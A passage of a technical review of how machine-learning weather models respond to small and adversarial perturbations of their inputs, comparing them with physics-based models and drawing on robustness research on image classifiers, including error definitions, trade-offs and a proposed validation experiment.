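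The missing effect may matter little for everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that it becomes the main source of forecast differences only when the initial error falls to about 10% of its current size. All the learned models reproduced the slower growth of larger errors, which dominates in practice. Selz and Craig also expect most of them to reproduce the leading singular vectors, but did not test this. They see possible exceptions in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent or a tropical cyclone moving into the middle latitudes.

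### Why small errors grow too slowly

Both research groups blame the training data. They disagree about which property of the data is responsible.

Selz and Craig point out that every training example starts from an analysis, an imperfect estimate of the atmosphere, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the experiment. A deterministic network trained to minimize its average error should learn to predict the average outcome over all the true states that a given analysis might represent. Two analyses that differ by far less than their own uncertainty represent almost the same set of states, so on this account a well-trained network should respond weakly to the difference and give almost the same forecast for both.

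Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead point to coarse-graining, meaning that the training data leave out small scales, fast changes or some variables altogether. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and networks are usually trained on snapshots of it 6 or 24 hours apart. These data don't resolve the individual clouds through which small errors first grow. Networks can still learn the average effect of clouds on larger weather systems, so they forecast well without the fast error growth.

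To separate the two explanations, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simple mathematical system named after the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. It has 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale processes. A computer generates the data exactly, so they contain no analysis errors. The team trained networks of identical design on different parts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts but lacked the butterfly effect. In networks trained on every variable at every time step, small errors grew quickly, at a rate similar to the original system's, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

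This experiment shows that analysis errors are not needed to remove the butterfly effect. It also weakens the idea that training for an average outcome is enough by itself, because all the networks used the same mean-squared-error training. Analysis errors could still have the same effect on their own, so both properties of the data may contribute in real weather models.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which Huawei published in four separately trained versions with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Normally, the shorter steps only fill the gaps between the longer ones, but the researchers ran each version continuously. They counted a forecast as skilful while its predicted departures from the seasonal norm in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface had a correlation above 0.6 with the actual departures. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour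 step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. As the step shortened, tiny errors also began to grow faster than large ones, first at small scales and then at larger ones, much as they do in ICON.

The result suggests that a learned model may be accurate partly because it responds weakly to small errors. However, the short-step version also needs many more steps, and each one can add error. A two-day forecast takes 48 one-hour steps, while a 9.3-day forecast takes only about nine 24-hour steps. The errors added by the extra steps, rather than more realistic physics, could therefore explain the loss of skill.

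Hassanzadeh and colleagues are also cautious about the faster growth. The 1-hour version produced too much variation at the smallest scales and could behave unphysically near the poles, so they excluded latitudes beyond 60° from their main growth measurements. The fastest growth did not always coincide with rain. They call the behaviour "butterfly-like" and say that more work is needed to separate instability from learned physics.

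An experiment that trained networks to predict the past from the present also suggests that learned models are less sensitive than the atmosphere. Friction and mixing erase information, so a physics-based simulation run backwards soon blows up. But a network trained on ERA5 predicted the past with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a similar network predicting the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the backward skill to the same coarse-graining, which leaves out most of the small-scale processes that make backward simulations fail.

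### Probabilistic models and long forecasts

Ensemble models might do better than deterministic ones, because developers train them to represent uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with four learned ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, version 1.0 of AIFS ENS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. It uses 50 forecasts from each model, again from 26 June 2021.

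At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread grew realistically, and in all four models the strongest differences moved from smaller to larger scales over time. But the models were poor at reproducing the fast early growth at small scales. This was clearest in NeuralGCM, whose DKE at scales of about 400 km began at less than a tenth of the ECMWF ensemble's and remained lower.

The evidence about the other three models is weaker. At that scale, they started with about as much spread as the ECMWF ensemble, whose spread had already reached its maximum, so there was no room for fast growth. The spread also came from the models' own random sampling. Selz and Craig had instead kept GenCast's sampling noise the same in every forecast, because it is much larger than the tiny errors they wanted to follow. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how these ensembles develop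 in normal use than of how they respond to a tiny change in the analysis.

Results for very large errors are more varied. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine learned models for up to two years. They also tested how the models respond when random noise is added to the initial state, with a standard deviation equal to that of each variable. For near-surface temperature, that is about 21 °C based on the *FABLE* data, so any forecaster could tell the noisy state from a real analysis.

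| Model | Response to the noise in Lehmann and colleagues' test |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Removes it and returns to realistic weather |
| SFNO (the network design behind the second FourCastNet) | Removes it and returns to realistic weather |
| Pangu-Weather | Reduces it but ends in unrealistic fields |
| AIFS | Mixed, with severely disturbed forecasts |
| GraphCast | Early, exponential growth of the error |
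| DLESyM (a smaller model) | Quickly amplifies it but remains stable |

In models that removed the noise, the difference between the noisy and the clean forecast shrank and then grew again within the first ten days. The noisy forecast had returned to plausible weather, but not to the same weather as the clean forecast. Aurora produced realistic forecasts even when the researchers replaced the initial state with a picture of a cat.

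A classifier's developer might welcome this kind of robustness, but a forecasting model that turns almost any input into plausible weather gives no sign when that input is wrong. The test also shows that "learned models respond too little" is too broad a claim, since GraphCast and AIFS did not clean up the same noise. It provides little evidence about subtle attacks, though, because the noise was random and enormous.

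### Why a weak response to noise does not rule out fragility

Supporters of the security view can accept all of these results, because a model's sensitivity depends on the direction of the input error. A model may respond too weakly to random errors and too strongly to one chosen deliberately.

Suppose that over two days the atmosphere doubles an error in almost all of a million directions and multiplies it by 10 in the most sensitive one. A network shrinks errors to a tenth of their size in almost all directions but multiplies them by 30 in that same sensitive direction. A random error is spread over all the directions, so it doubles in the atmosphere and shrinks to about a tenth of its size in the network. A test with random noise would therefore correctly show that the network's response is about 20 times too weak, while an attack along the sensitive direction would correctly show that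 it is three times too strong.

Real models show the same kind of unevenness. Winkler and Denhard found, in the same series of forecasts, that Pangu-Weather damps random noise but amplifies singular vectors. Aurora removed noise from the weather fields but failed when Lehmann and colleagues perturbed only its fixed maps of land, soil and terrain. In another test, they gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June, and within days both models' forecasts had shifted to summer conditions. The researchers did not optimize any of these changes to do harm, but the results show that tolerance of one kind of error is poor evidence of tolerance of another.

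The explanations for the missing butterfly effect don't settle the matter either. Selz and Craig's argument applies to an ideally trained network, which averages over all the states that an analysis might represent. A real network learns from about 40 years of data and may be far from this ideal in directions that natural errors almost never take, which are the directions an optimizer searches for.

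The butterfly effect also can't easily explain the GenCast results. The attack's perturbations were small enough that fast growth of small-scale errors would probably matter in the real atmosphere. But this growth starts in clouds and rain and isn't directed toward any particular outcome. It could make a two-day forecast somewhat less certain, but it is unlikely to raise the temperature of one chosen city by 25 °C.

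Attacks on GraphCast add some direct evidence of unrealistic behaviour. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026) optimized the initial state to control the tracks of tropical cyclones. The attacks moved the storms effectively, as Hoffman's method had done in a physics-based model, but the altered forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces) and were even more blurred than usual. The same happened with a version of GraphCast fine-tuned to produce sharper fields. The storms' new paths could still be a reasonable response to the perturbations, even though the storms' structure was not.

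This case lacks a measurement of how fast the most sensitive patterns grow in both kinds of model under the same conditions. Winkler and Denhard's method would suit this comparison because it needs only ordinary forecasts and also works with physics-based models. DWD could run the search on ICON and Pangu-Weather from the same analyses, with the same limit on perturbation size, and then start each model from the patterns found in the other. If patterns that grow quickly in Pangu-Weather also grew quickly in ICON, that would support the view that the network has learned the atmosphere's own sensitivity. If they died away in ICON, the network's sensitivity would look more like an image classifier's.

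## What counts as an error and which perturbations are allowed

The correct forecast depends on the input, so a forecast that changes after an attack is not necessarily wrong. It may correctly predict what the perturbed atmosphere would have done. Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from checking the forecast against different outcomes.

### Three definitions of an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the classifier literature. Each compares the model's prediction for the perturbed input with something different. The definitions also work for continuous outputs such as weather maps.

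Let F be the forecast model and Φ the true evolution of the atmosphere. F(x) is the forecast from state x, and Φ(x) is the weather that actually follows state x. Double bars denote the distance between two weather maps.

| Quantity | Formula | Term used by Diochnos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast change | ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ | Prediction change |
| Fixed-target error | ‖F(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ | Corrupted instance |
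| True-response error | ‖F(x + δ) − Φ(x + δ)‖ | Error region |

The definitions agree if the model is right about the original input and the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Two photographs that look the same to people meet the second condition. If a perturbation changes the correct answer, even a perfect model can seem fragile, because its output changes too. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition, which corresponds to true-response error.

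A bad model can also seem robust. Suppose the inputs are random lists of yes-or-no values, and the correct answer is yes when four particular values are all yes. A model has wrongly learned to answer yes only when 100 particular values are all yes. By Diochnos and colleagues' formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 values on average to change the model's answer, but no more than five on average to reach an input that the model gets wrong. Setting the four values to yes is usually enough, because the correct answer becomes yes while the model's answer stays no.

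The recommended definition is hard to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no correct labels for perturbed inputs, and uses the fixed-target definition instead.

The attacks on weather models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues compared FourCastNet's perturbed forecasts with the weather that followed the original state, which gives the fixed-target error. Imgrund and colleagues measured the forecast change at the chosen city. Deng and colleagues measured how close the forecast came to the attacker's target, which shows how well the attack worked but not whether the model was wrong.

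In their aircraft-wing experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the correct answer fixed by not perturbing the airspeed, angle or wing shape, since small changes to those could alter the real flow. The same approach isn't possible with FourCastNet, because all 20 of its input variables describe the atmosphere itself.

### How much of a large forecast change must be error

The fixed-target error can't exceed the true-response error plus the true response:

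‖F(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − Φ(x + δ)‖ + ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖

This is the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. A large fixed-target error can therefore come from a fault in the model, the atmosphere's own sensitivity, or both.

The same inequality gives a minimum for the model's error. In the GenCast attack, the temperature forecast for a city rose by about 25 °C. Suppose the original forecast was wrong by 2 °C and the perturbation would have changed the real temperature by 3 °C. The new forecast would then be wrong by at least 20 °C. A rough upper limit on the true response is enough to show an error here, but a forecast that moved by 4 °C would require a much better estimate.

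In practice, Φ(x) is also somewhat uncertain. The analysis differs from the real atmosphere, so the observed weather is not exactly what would follow from the analysis. A grid also leaves out small-scale detail, so many slightly different atmospheres fit the same grid values. For a two-day temperature forecast, this uncertainty is probably small compared with 25 °C. At longer lead times, comparing the range of possible outcomes before and after the perturbation would make more sense.

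### An example with three models

A small example shows how a test based on forecast change can rank models wrongly. Every model's forecast is exact for one reference state, and we measure everything as a departure from that state. The state has two components, and over the forecast period the true atmosphere multiplies component 1 by 4 and component 2 by 0.5.

- Model A copies the truth.
- Model B copies the truth but also adds component 2 to output 1.
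- Model C multiplies component 1 by 1 instead of 4 and is otherwise correct.

An attacker perturbs one component at a time by 0.1. The original forecasts are exact, so the forecast change equals the fixed-target error.

| Model | Perturbed component | Fixed-target error | True-response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
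| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |

Model A is perfect, even though its forecast moves by 0.4. Model C looks four times as robust but has the largest true-response error of the three.

An ordinary attack would also largely miss the fault in model B. If the attacker can perturb both components at once and only the total length is limited, to 0.1, the perturbation that changes B's forecast most lies almost entirely in component 1. It changes the forecast by 0.41, of which only about 0.025 is error. The more serious fault is in component 2, which changes the forecast much less.

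To find faults, the attacker should maximize the true-response error instead. For small perturbations, this means finding the δ that makes (J_F − J_Φ)δ as large as possible, where J_F and J_Φ are the Jacobians of the model and of the true evolution. The attacker would then pick component 2 for model B and component 1 for model C, and would find nothing in model A. J_Φ is unknown for the real atmosphere.

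### Models that respond too little

Vision researchers have studied classifiers that fail in the same way as model C. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that deep networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and not sensitive enough to many relevant ones. They could change the content that determines the class of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its correct label changes but the classifier's answer does not.

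Training against ordinary attacks can make this worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of limited size were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than classifiers trained without this defense.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on handwritten digits. For each digit, they searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. They asked people to label the altered images and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

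When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the brightness range, people saw a different digit in 37% of the images altered by the automated method and 88% of those altered by hand. One of the tested classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of this size could move its answer away from the original label. The guarantee was valid, but the classifier matched people's labels on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the handmade ones, because the original label was often no longer correct.

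Tramèr and colleagues blame the way researchers measure the size of a change. Adding up pixel differences doesn't reliably match what people see, so some small changes alter the digit and some larger ones don't. Any single size limit will either exclude changes that preserve the digit or include changes that alter it. They also prove that building a distance measure that always matches the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Their experiments use only simple digits because no other vision task had classifiers that withstood sizable perturbations, but they expect the same trade-off elsewhere.

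The trade-off is harder to avoid in forecasting. A clearly written digit remains the same digit under small enough changes, but in a chaotic atmosphere even the smallest perturbation changes the future a little. A forecast has a practical margin only if users can ignore small differences, and that margin depends on the direction of the perturbation. If a difference of 0.2 is acceptable in the two-component example, component 1 can change by at most 0.05 and component 2 by at most 0.4, so no single size limit suits both.

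Pangu-Weather's weak response to tiny errors could be a real example of this fault. If ICON's response is correct, Pangu-Weather behaves like model C when errors are tiny, and it would score well on a standard robustness test.

### Estimating the true response

Researchers can measure the true-response error directly when a computer program can compute the truth. Zhang and colleagues did this for methane using VASP, a program that calculates molecular energies and forces from quantum mechanics. They used it to produce 200 arrangements of the atoms for training and validating a network and 40 more for testing it. They then shifted the atoms in the test arrangements by about 1% and ran VASP again.

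The network's predictions were far from the new values, especially for shifts chosen using FGSM. This is a fault even by the stricter definition. VASP is an ideal reference because it also produced the training data, so it computes exactly what the network was supposed to learn. But the network was trained on only 160 examples of a single small molecule, and more data might have reduced the fault.

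No program can play this role for the atmosphere. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, had to deal with this when they looked for changes to GenCast's state that would reduce heavy rain. They collected 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022 and changed the wind and temperature 12 hours before the forecast rain. They compared their own method with an adapted version of Imgrund and colleagues' attack, and used three indirect tests of plausibility:

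- **Height.** Heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle atmosphere, but the attack made its largest changes higher up.
- **Internal representations.** The attack moved GenCast's internal representations further from those that real weather data produce.
- **Effect on another model.** Ueyama and colleagues added the same changes to GraphCast's input. In the three cases they show, the attack reduced the rain in India and Brazil but not sufficiently in Japan.

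In some cases, the attack also made the rain in GenCast's forecast almost disappear without increasing rain nearby, which Ueyama and colleagues consider unrealistic. These results suggest that the attack exploits faults in the model, but none of the tests measures how the atmosphere would respond. The second test uses the attacked model as the standard for what is realistic, and the third can't detect a fault that both models learned from ERA5. A related study, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), found that starting states optimized for GraphCast also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, but by less.

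A physics-based model is a better reference because it doesn't learn its large-scale dynamics from the same archive. If P is such a model, one can compare the two responses:

‖[F(x + δ) − F(x)] − [P(x + δ) − P(x)]‖

Subtracting each model's original forecast from its perturbed forecast removes any error that is the same in both. If the perturbation raises the learned model's temperature forecast for a city by 25 °C and the physics-based model's by 1 °C, the mismatch is 24 °C.

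The physics-based model also makes errors. If its response could be wrong by up to 3 °C, the learned model's response is wrong by somewhere between 21 and 27 °C. The test can therefore reveal a large fault, but a mismatch of 2 °C could come entirely from the physics-based model. Running several physics-based models would give some idea of this uncertainty, though they may share errors, for example in how they represent clouds.

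Numerical noise also limits how small a response researchers can measure without averaging over many runs. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WRF-JAX v1.1.28*, measured this noise in WRF, a widely used regional physics-based model. They ran each of 27 ten-day forecasts twice, changing only how they divided the map among 128 processors, which alters the order of rounding. The typical wind difference between the two runs was about 0.55 metres per second after one day and 1 metre per second after ten. Both runs received the same weather at the edges of the region, which limits how far they can drift apart.

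### Using gradients to search for faults

Checking a known perturbation requires only ordinary runs of a physics-based model, but searching for the perturbation that causes the largest mismatch between that model and the learned one is much easier with gradients from both. The existing gradient code for WRF covers only simplified versions of processes such as clouds and radiation.

WRF-JAX, which Yuan and colleagues released in October 2026, removes that restriction for one standard configuration of WRF. It is a version of the model written in JAX, a programming framework that can calculate gradients automatically. Its forecasts differed from WRF's by slightly more than two runs of WRF differed from each other. For wind, temperature and moisture, the typical ratio of the first difference to the second was 1.05 to 1.07 after one day and 1.02 to 1.04 after ten.

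Yuan and colleagues tested the gradients by perturbing the starting state in 500 random directions for each of four variables, at three sizes. They compared the change the gradient predicted with the change in actual runs. The direction was correct in all 6,000 comparisons, and the typical difference in size was between 3% and 10%, depending on the variable and perturbation size. They attribute the differences partly to rounding and partly to the model's thresholds and lookup tables, which make its output change abruptly in places.

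This is still far from what a search for faults in two-day forecasts would need. The gradient test covered 100 steps of 18 seconds, or half an hour of weather, and used a single starting date. A two-day forecast would take 9,600 steps. The test also used random directions, while an optimizer would search for unusual ones, where the gradients might be less reliable. And WRF-JAX covers a region about 2,100 km across, so it can't simulate the effects of a global perturbation.

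Meteorologists use the term conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) for the permitted perturbation that changes a forecast most. The definition does not assume that the change is linear, and it is equivalent to that of an untargeted adversarial perturbation. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) uses a learned model's gradients to find several CNOPs and builds ensembles for tropical cyclones from them.

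*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) describes a test close to the one needed here. It computes CNOPs in the learned model FuXi and adds them to the starting state of WRF. If FuXi has learned realistic physics, the perturbations should grow quickly and develop similarly in both models. That would show that FuXi's greatest sensitivity is realistic, but it wouldn't rule out a fault like model B's, in a direction that moves the forecast less.

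### Why chosen perturbations always beat random ones

Even a perfect model responds far more to a perturbation chosen to change its output than to a random one. Suppose the output of interest is tomorrow's temperature in one city, and a small perturbation δ changes it by g·δ, where g is the gradient of that temperature with respect to the input. If δ has length r, the largest possible change is r‖g‖, which occurs when δ points along the gradient. A typical random perturbation of the same length changes the temperature by about r‖g‖/√n, where n is the number of input values, so the chosen perturbation has about √n times the effect.

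One of GenCast's two input analyses has about five million values, which gives a factor of about 2,200. The derivation assumes only that the output is approximately linear, so a perfect forecast model would have the same factor. Zhang and colleagues' finding that FGSM disturbed FourCastNet more than random noise did is therefore not by itself evidence of a fault.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the same √n rule holds for classifiers if the boundary between two labels is not too strongly curved. They also studied an attacker who can use only some directions. An attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of directions needs a perturbation about 10 times as large as an unrestricted attacker needs.

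Restrictions matter in weather forecasting because errors in an analysis can't take just any form. Suppose, for illustration, that they must be combinations of 10,000 independent patterns of equal size. If both the chosen and the random perturbation are limited to such combinations, the factor falls from 2,200 to √10,000, or 100.

The restriction also weakens the attack, but it is hard to say by how much. If the 10,000 patterns were unrelated to the weather, Fawzi and colleagues' rule implies that the attacker would need a perturbation about 22 times as large. But real background errors are related to the weather, because they develop during a short forecast and tend to include patterns that grow. The restriction may therefore remove many noise-like perturbations while keeping those to which the real atmosphere is sensitive.

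### Which perturbations could reach a forecast model

Background errors at neighbouring places tend to be similar. Suppose the typical temperature error at each of two neighbouring grid points is 1 °C, with a correlation of 0.9. An error of +1 °C at both points is quite ordinary, but +1 °C at one and −1 °C at the other would be very unusual. A plain size limit treats the two patterns alike. If the matrix B describes the sizes and correlations of the background errors, a more suitable limit is

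δᵀB⁻¹δ ≤ r²

Under this limit, the pattern with opposite signs must be about 4.4 times smaller than the pattern with equal signs. Research on CNOPs already uses limits of this general form. For example, *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) weights the parts of the initial perturbation with a matrix, though such a matrix need not describe the background errors.

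Perturbed variables must also be consistent with each other. Away from the equator, large-scale winds nearly balance differences in pressure. At 45° latitude, a pressure change of 1 hPa across 1,000 km corresponds to a wind change of about 0.8 metres per second near the surface, ignoring friction. An attacker who changes the pressure but not the wind creates an imbalance, much of which the real atmosphere sheds as waves within hours. Ueyama and colleagues warn that unbalanced perturbations may also decay quickly in a physics-based model. A learned model might respond quite differently, because nothing forces it to remove the imbalance in the same way.

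Data assimilation filters the attacker's changes further. In the earlier example of a forecast and a thermometer, one fifth of a false reading reached the analysis. Suppose two neighbouring grid points each have a thermometer of the same quality. If an attacker raises both readings by 1 °C, the analysis rises by about 0.32 °C at both points. Raising one reading and lowering the other by 1 °C changes the analysis by only about 0.02 °C at each point, because the assimilation treats such a sharp difference mainly as measurement error.

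An attacker who knows the assimilation system could still look for false observations that produce the most harmful analysis. The system's correlations are estimates, and mistakes in them could make such an attack easier. But the attacker would search a much smaller set of perturbations than in the published attacks.

The limits in those attacks only partly reflect these constraints. Imgrund and colleagues limited the perturbation's mean and standard deviation separately for each variable, which allows sharp differences between neighbouring points and winds that don't fit the pressure. Deng and colleagues checked whether the *FABLE* attack preserved the spatial and temporal correlations in the whole weather map. That is a weak test, because the original weather dominates these correlations. In a field that varies by 21 °C, a change of 0.2 °C hardly affects them, whatever the pattern of the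 change. Comparing the perturbation itself with typical background errors would be more informative.

Some researchers who build ensembles already use realistic perturbations. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) starts some of its forecasts from the slightly different analyses ECMWF produces to represent uncertainty. It avoids adding plain noise because earlier studies found that small, unstructured perturbations give learned ensembles too little spread. The differences between these analyses could also define what an attacker may change. With 50 independent differences of equal size, a chosen perturbation would be only about seven times as effective as a random one. This limit on the attacker is probably too strict for a security test, because 50 examples can't represent every possible error.

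### The same debate in vision

Vision researchers also disagree about which perturbations to allow. Limits on pixel changes are simple and make results easy to compare, but they ignore what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original that changed its pixels by the same total amount, and the picture still showed a goldfinch.

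One alternative is to require that the perturbed input still look like natural data. Researchers often describe natural images as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and allow only perturbations that stay close to it. This rule excludes strange inputs, but an attacker has no reason to follow it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore say that a classifier should correctly label every input that people can label, even one that would never occur naturally.

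Ueyama and colleagues' own method applies the manifold idea to weather. It adjusts GenCast's output while the model is still removing noise, so later steps can pull the result back towards realistic weather. The resulting changes were smaller than those of the adapted attack, but they still reduced the forecast rain in the target area by 31% to 85% on average, depending on the strength of the adjustment, compared with 95% for the attack. Even fairly realistic perturbations can therefore change a forecast considerably. However, GenCast may misrepresent what weather is realistic, and the method doesn't show whether the real rain would have decreased.

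The case for excluding unrealistic inputs is stronger in forecasting than in vision, because falsified observations have to pass through data assimilation. An attacker who breaks into the forecasting centre and changes the finished analysis would avoid this step, so the looser limits in the published studies are appropriate for that kind of attack.

### An experiment that would settle the question

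Researchers could test both the error and the credibility of the inputs in one experiment, using the cities and dates from the GenCast study:

1. Alter the data from one satellite and run the full assimilation, with its usual quality checks, to produce a perturbed analysis. A simpler version would combine the differences between a centre's perturbed analyses.
2. Search for the permitted change that moves GenCast's two-day forecast most. As a control, draw random changes of the same size from the same permitted set.
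3. Add the resulting changes in the analysis to the starting states of at least two global physics-based models. Run each model several times with and without them, and average the results to reduce the noise.
4. Compare GenCast's response with those of the physics-based models.

If GenCast's temperature forecast rose by 20 °C and the physics-based forecasts by only 1 or 2 °C, GenCast would have a serious fault that an attacker could exploit. If all the forecasts changed by similar amounts, the sensitivity would probably be a property of the atmosphere, and switching back to physics-based models would not remove it. If no permitted perturbation changed GenCast's forecast much, the published attack would depend on inputs that falsified observations can't produce. The experiment would be inconclusive if the physics-based models disagreed with each other as much as they did with GenCast.

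## Whether robustness costs forecast accuracy

If such an experiment showed that GenCast overreacts to falsified data, its developers would want to make it less sensitive. Experience with image classifiers suggests that this could make ordinary forecasts worse. The loss of accuracy should depend on where the sensitivity comes from. Removing a response that the real atmosphere would not have need not reduce accuracy, but suppressing the atmosphere's real error growth will make forecasts worse.

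### The trade-off in image classifiers

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, measured the trade-off with TRADES, a training method that adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for the most damaging perturbed version that an attack can find. A weight sets how much this penalty counts.

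They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the weight from 0.1 to 5, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same increase lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7%.

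A comparison of existing networks points the same way. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) fitted a curve to 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. By that curve, attacking a model with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the pixel change needed at 60%. The paper suggests that this is because a model has to be sensitive to fine detail to tell similar dog breeds apart, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity.

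Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some tasks force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In their example, one input matches the correct label 95% of the time, and thousands of others are each weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. The sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak input by 0.06 can make them all look like inputs of the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong input keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack, while any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right.

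Zhang, Xing and colleagues give a simpler example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between positive and negative at intervals of ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker who can move the input by ε can always change its answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Both proofs hold the label fixed while the attacker changes the input. In the interval example, the new input has a different correct label, which the perfect classifier predicts. In the example with many weak hints, the evidence at the new input favours the other label. The trade-off in both examples therefore depends on using fixed-target error.

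### Whether better data or training could remove it

It is usually reasonable to keep a photograph's label fixed after an attack, because people still see the same object. Some researchers argue that a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust, and that robust classifiers lose accuracy because of current training methods.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 of the brightness range in at least one pixel, while attacks in robustness experiments usually change a pixel by at most 0.031. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues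 conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in the datasets they measured. They found that robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and that dropout, a standard remedy for this, narrowed the gap.

Their proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not how to train one. They measured distances only between the images in the datasets, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy examples.

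Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to limited data. They illustrate this with a curve fitted to a few points on a staircase. A straight line through the points follows the staircase fairly well. If the curve must also be flat around each point, as the true steps are, it bends sharply and misses the overall slope. The added information is correct, but there are too few points to show how the steps connect.

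Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a new network then trains against attacks on both the original and the newly labelled images. With 500,000 extra images, this improved both kinds of accuracy compared with adversarial training on the original data:

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
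|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra data reduced the loss in ordinary accuracy but did not remove it. But for small rotations and shifts of the image, robust self-training raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.8%. These results date from 2020, so they don't show what the best robust classifiers can do now.

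The evidence is mixed on whether more training data reduces the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank as the labelled dataset grew, and they expect it to vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when images were scarce but reduced it when they were plentiful.

Neither defence of robust classifiers transfers directly to weather. Yang and colleagues' argument relies on gaps between classes, but forecasts have no classes. Raghunathan and colleagues' analysis assumes that the permitted changes to the input don't change the correct answer.

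### A linear forecast

Regression predicts a number instead of a label, so it is closer to forecasting than classification is. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) derived the best possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness for a linear model in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They also compared the prediction from the perturbed input with the original outcome.

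A simple example shows how this affects a forecast. Let y be tomorrow's temperature in one city, relative to normal, and suppose that y = β·x exactly, where x is today's inputs. The inputs are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. We choose units in which β has length 1, so y also has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change x by a Euclidean distance of up to r.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best robust model is a scaled-down copy of the true one, so its forecast is c(β·x), with c between 0 and 1. The attacker's best move adds cr to the error that is already there, (1 − c)|y|. Squaring the total and averaging over all inputs gives the worst-case fixed-target error:

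(1 − c)² + c²r² + 2√(2/π) · c(1 − c)r

For r up to √(2/π), or about 0.80, this error is smallest at c = 1, so the best robust model is the true one. Beyond that, the best c falls quickly, to 0.75 at r = 0.9 and 0.5 at r = 1. From about r = 1.25, the best robust model's output no longer depends on its input.

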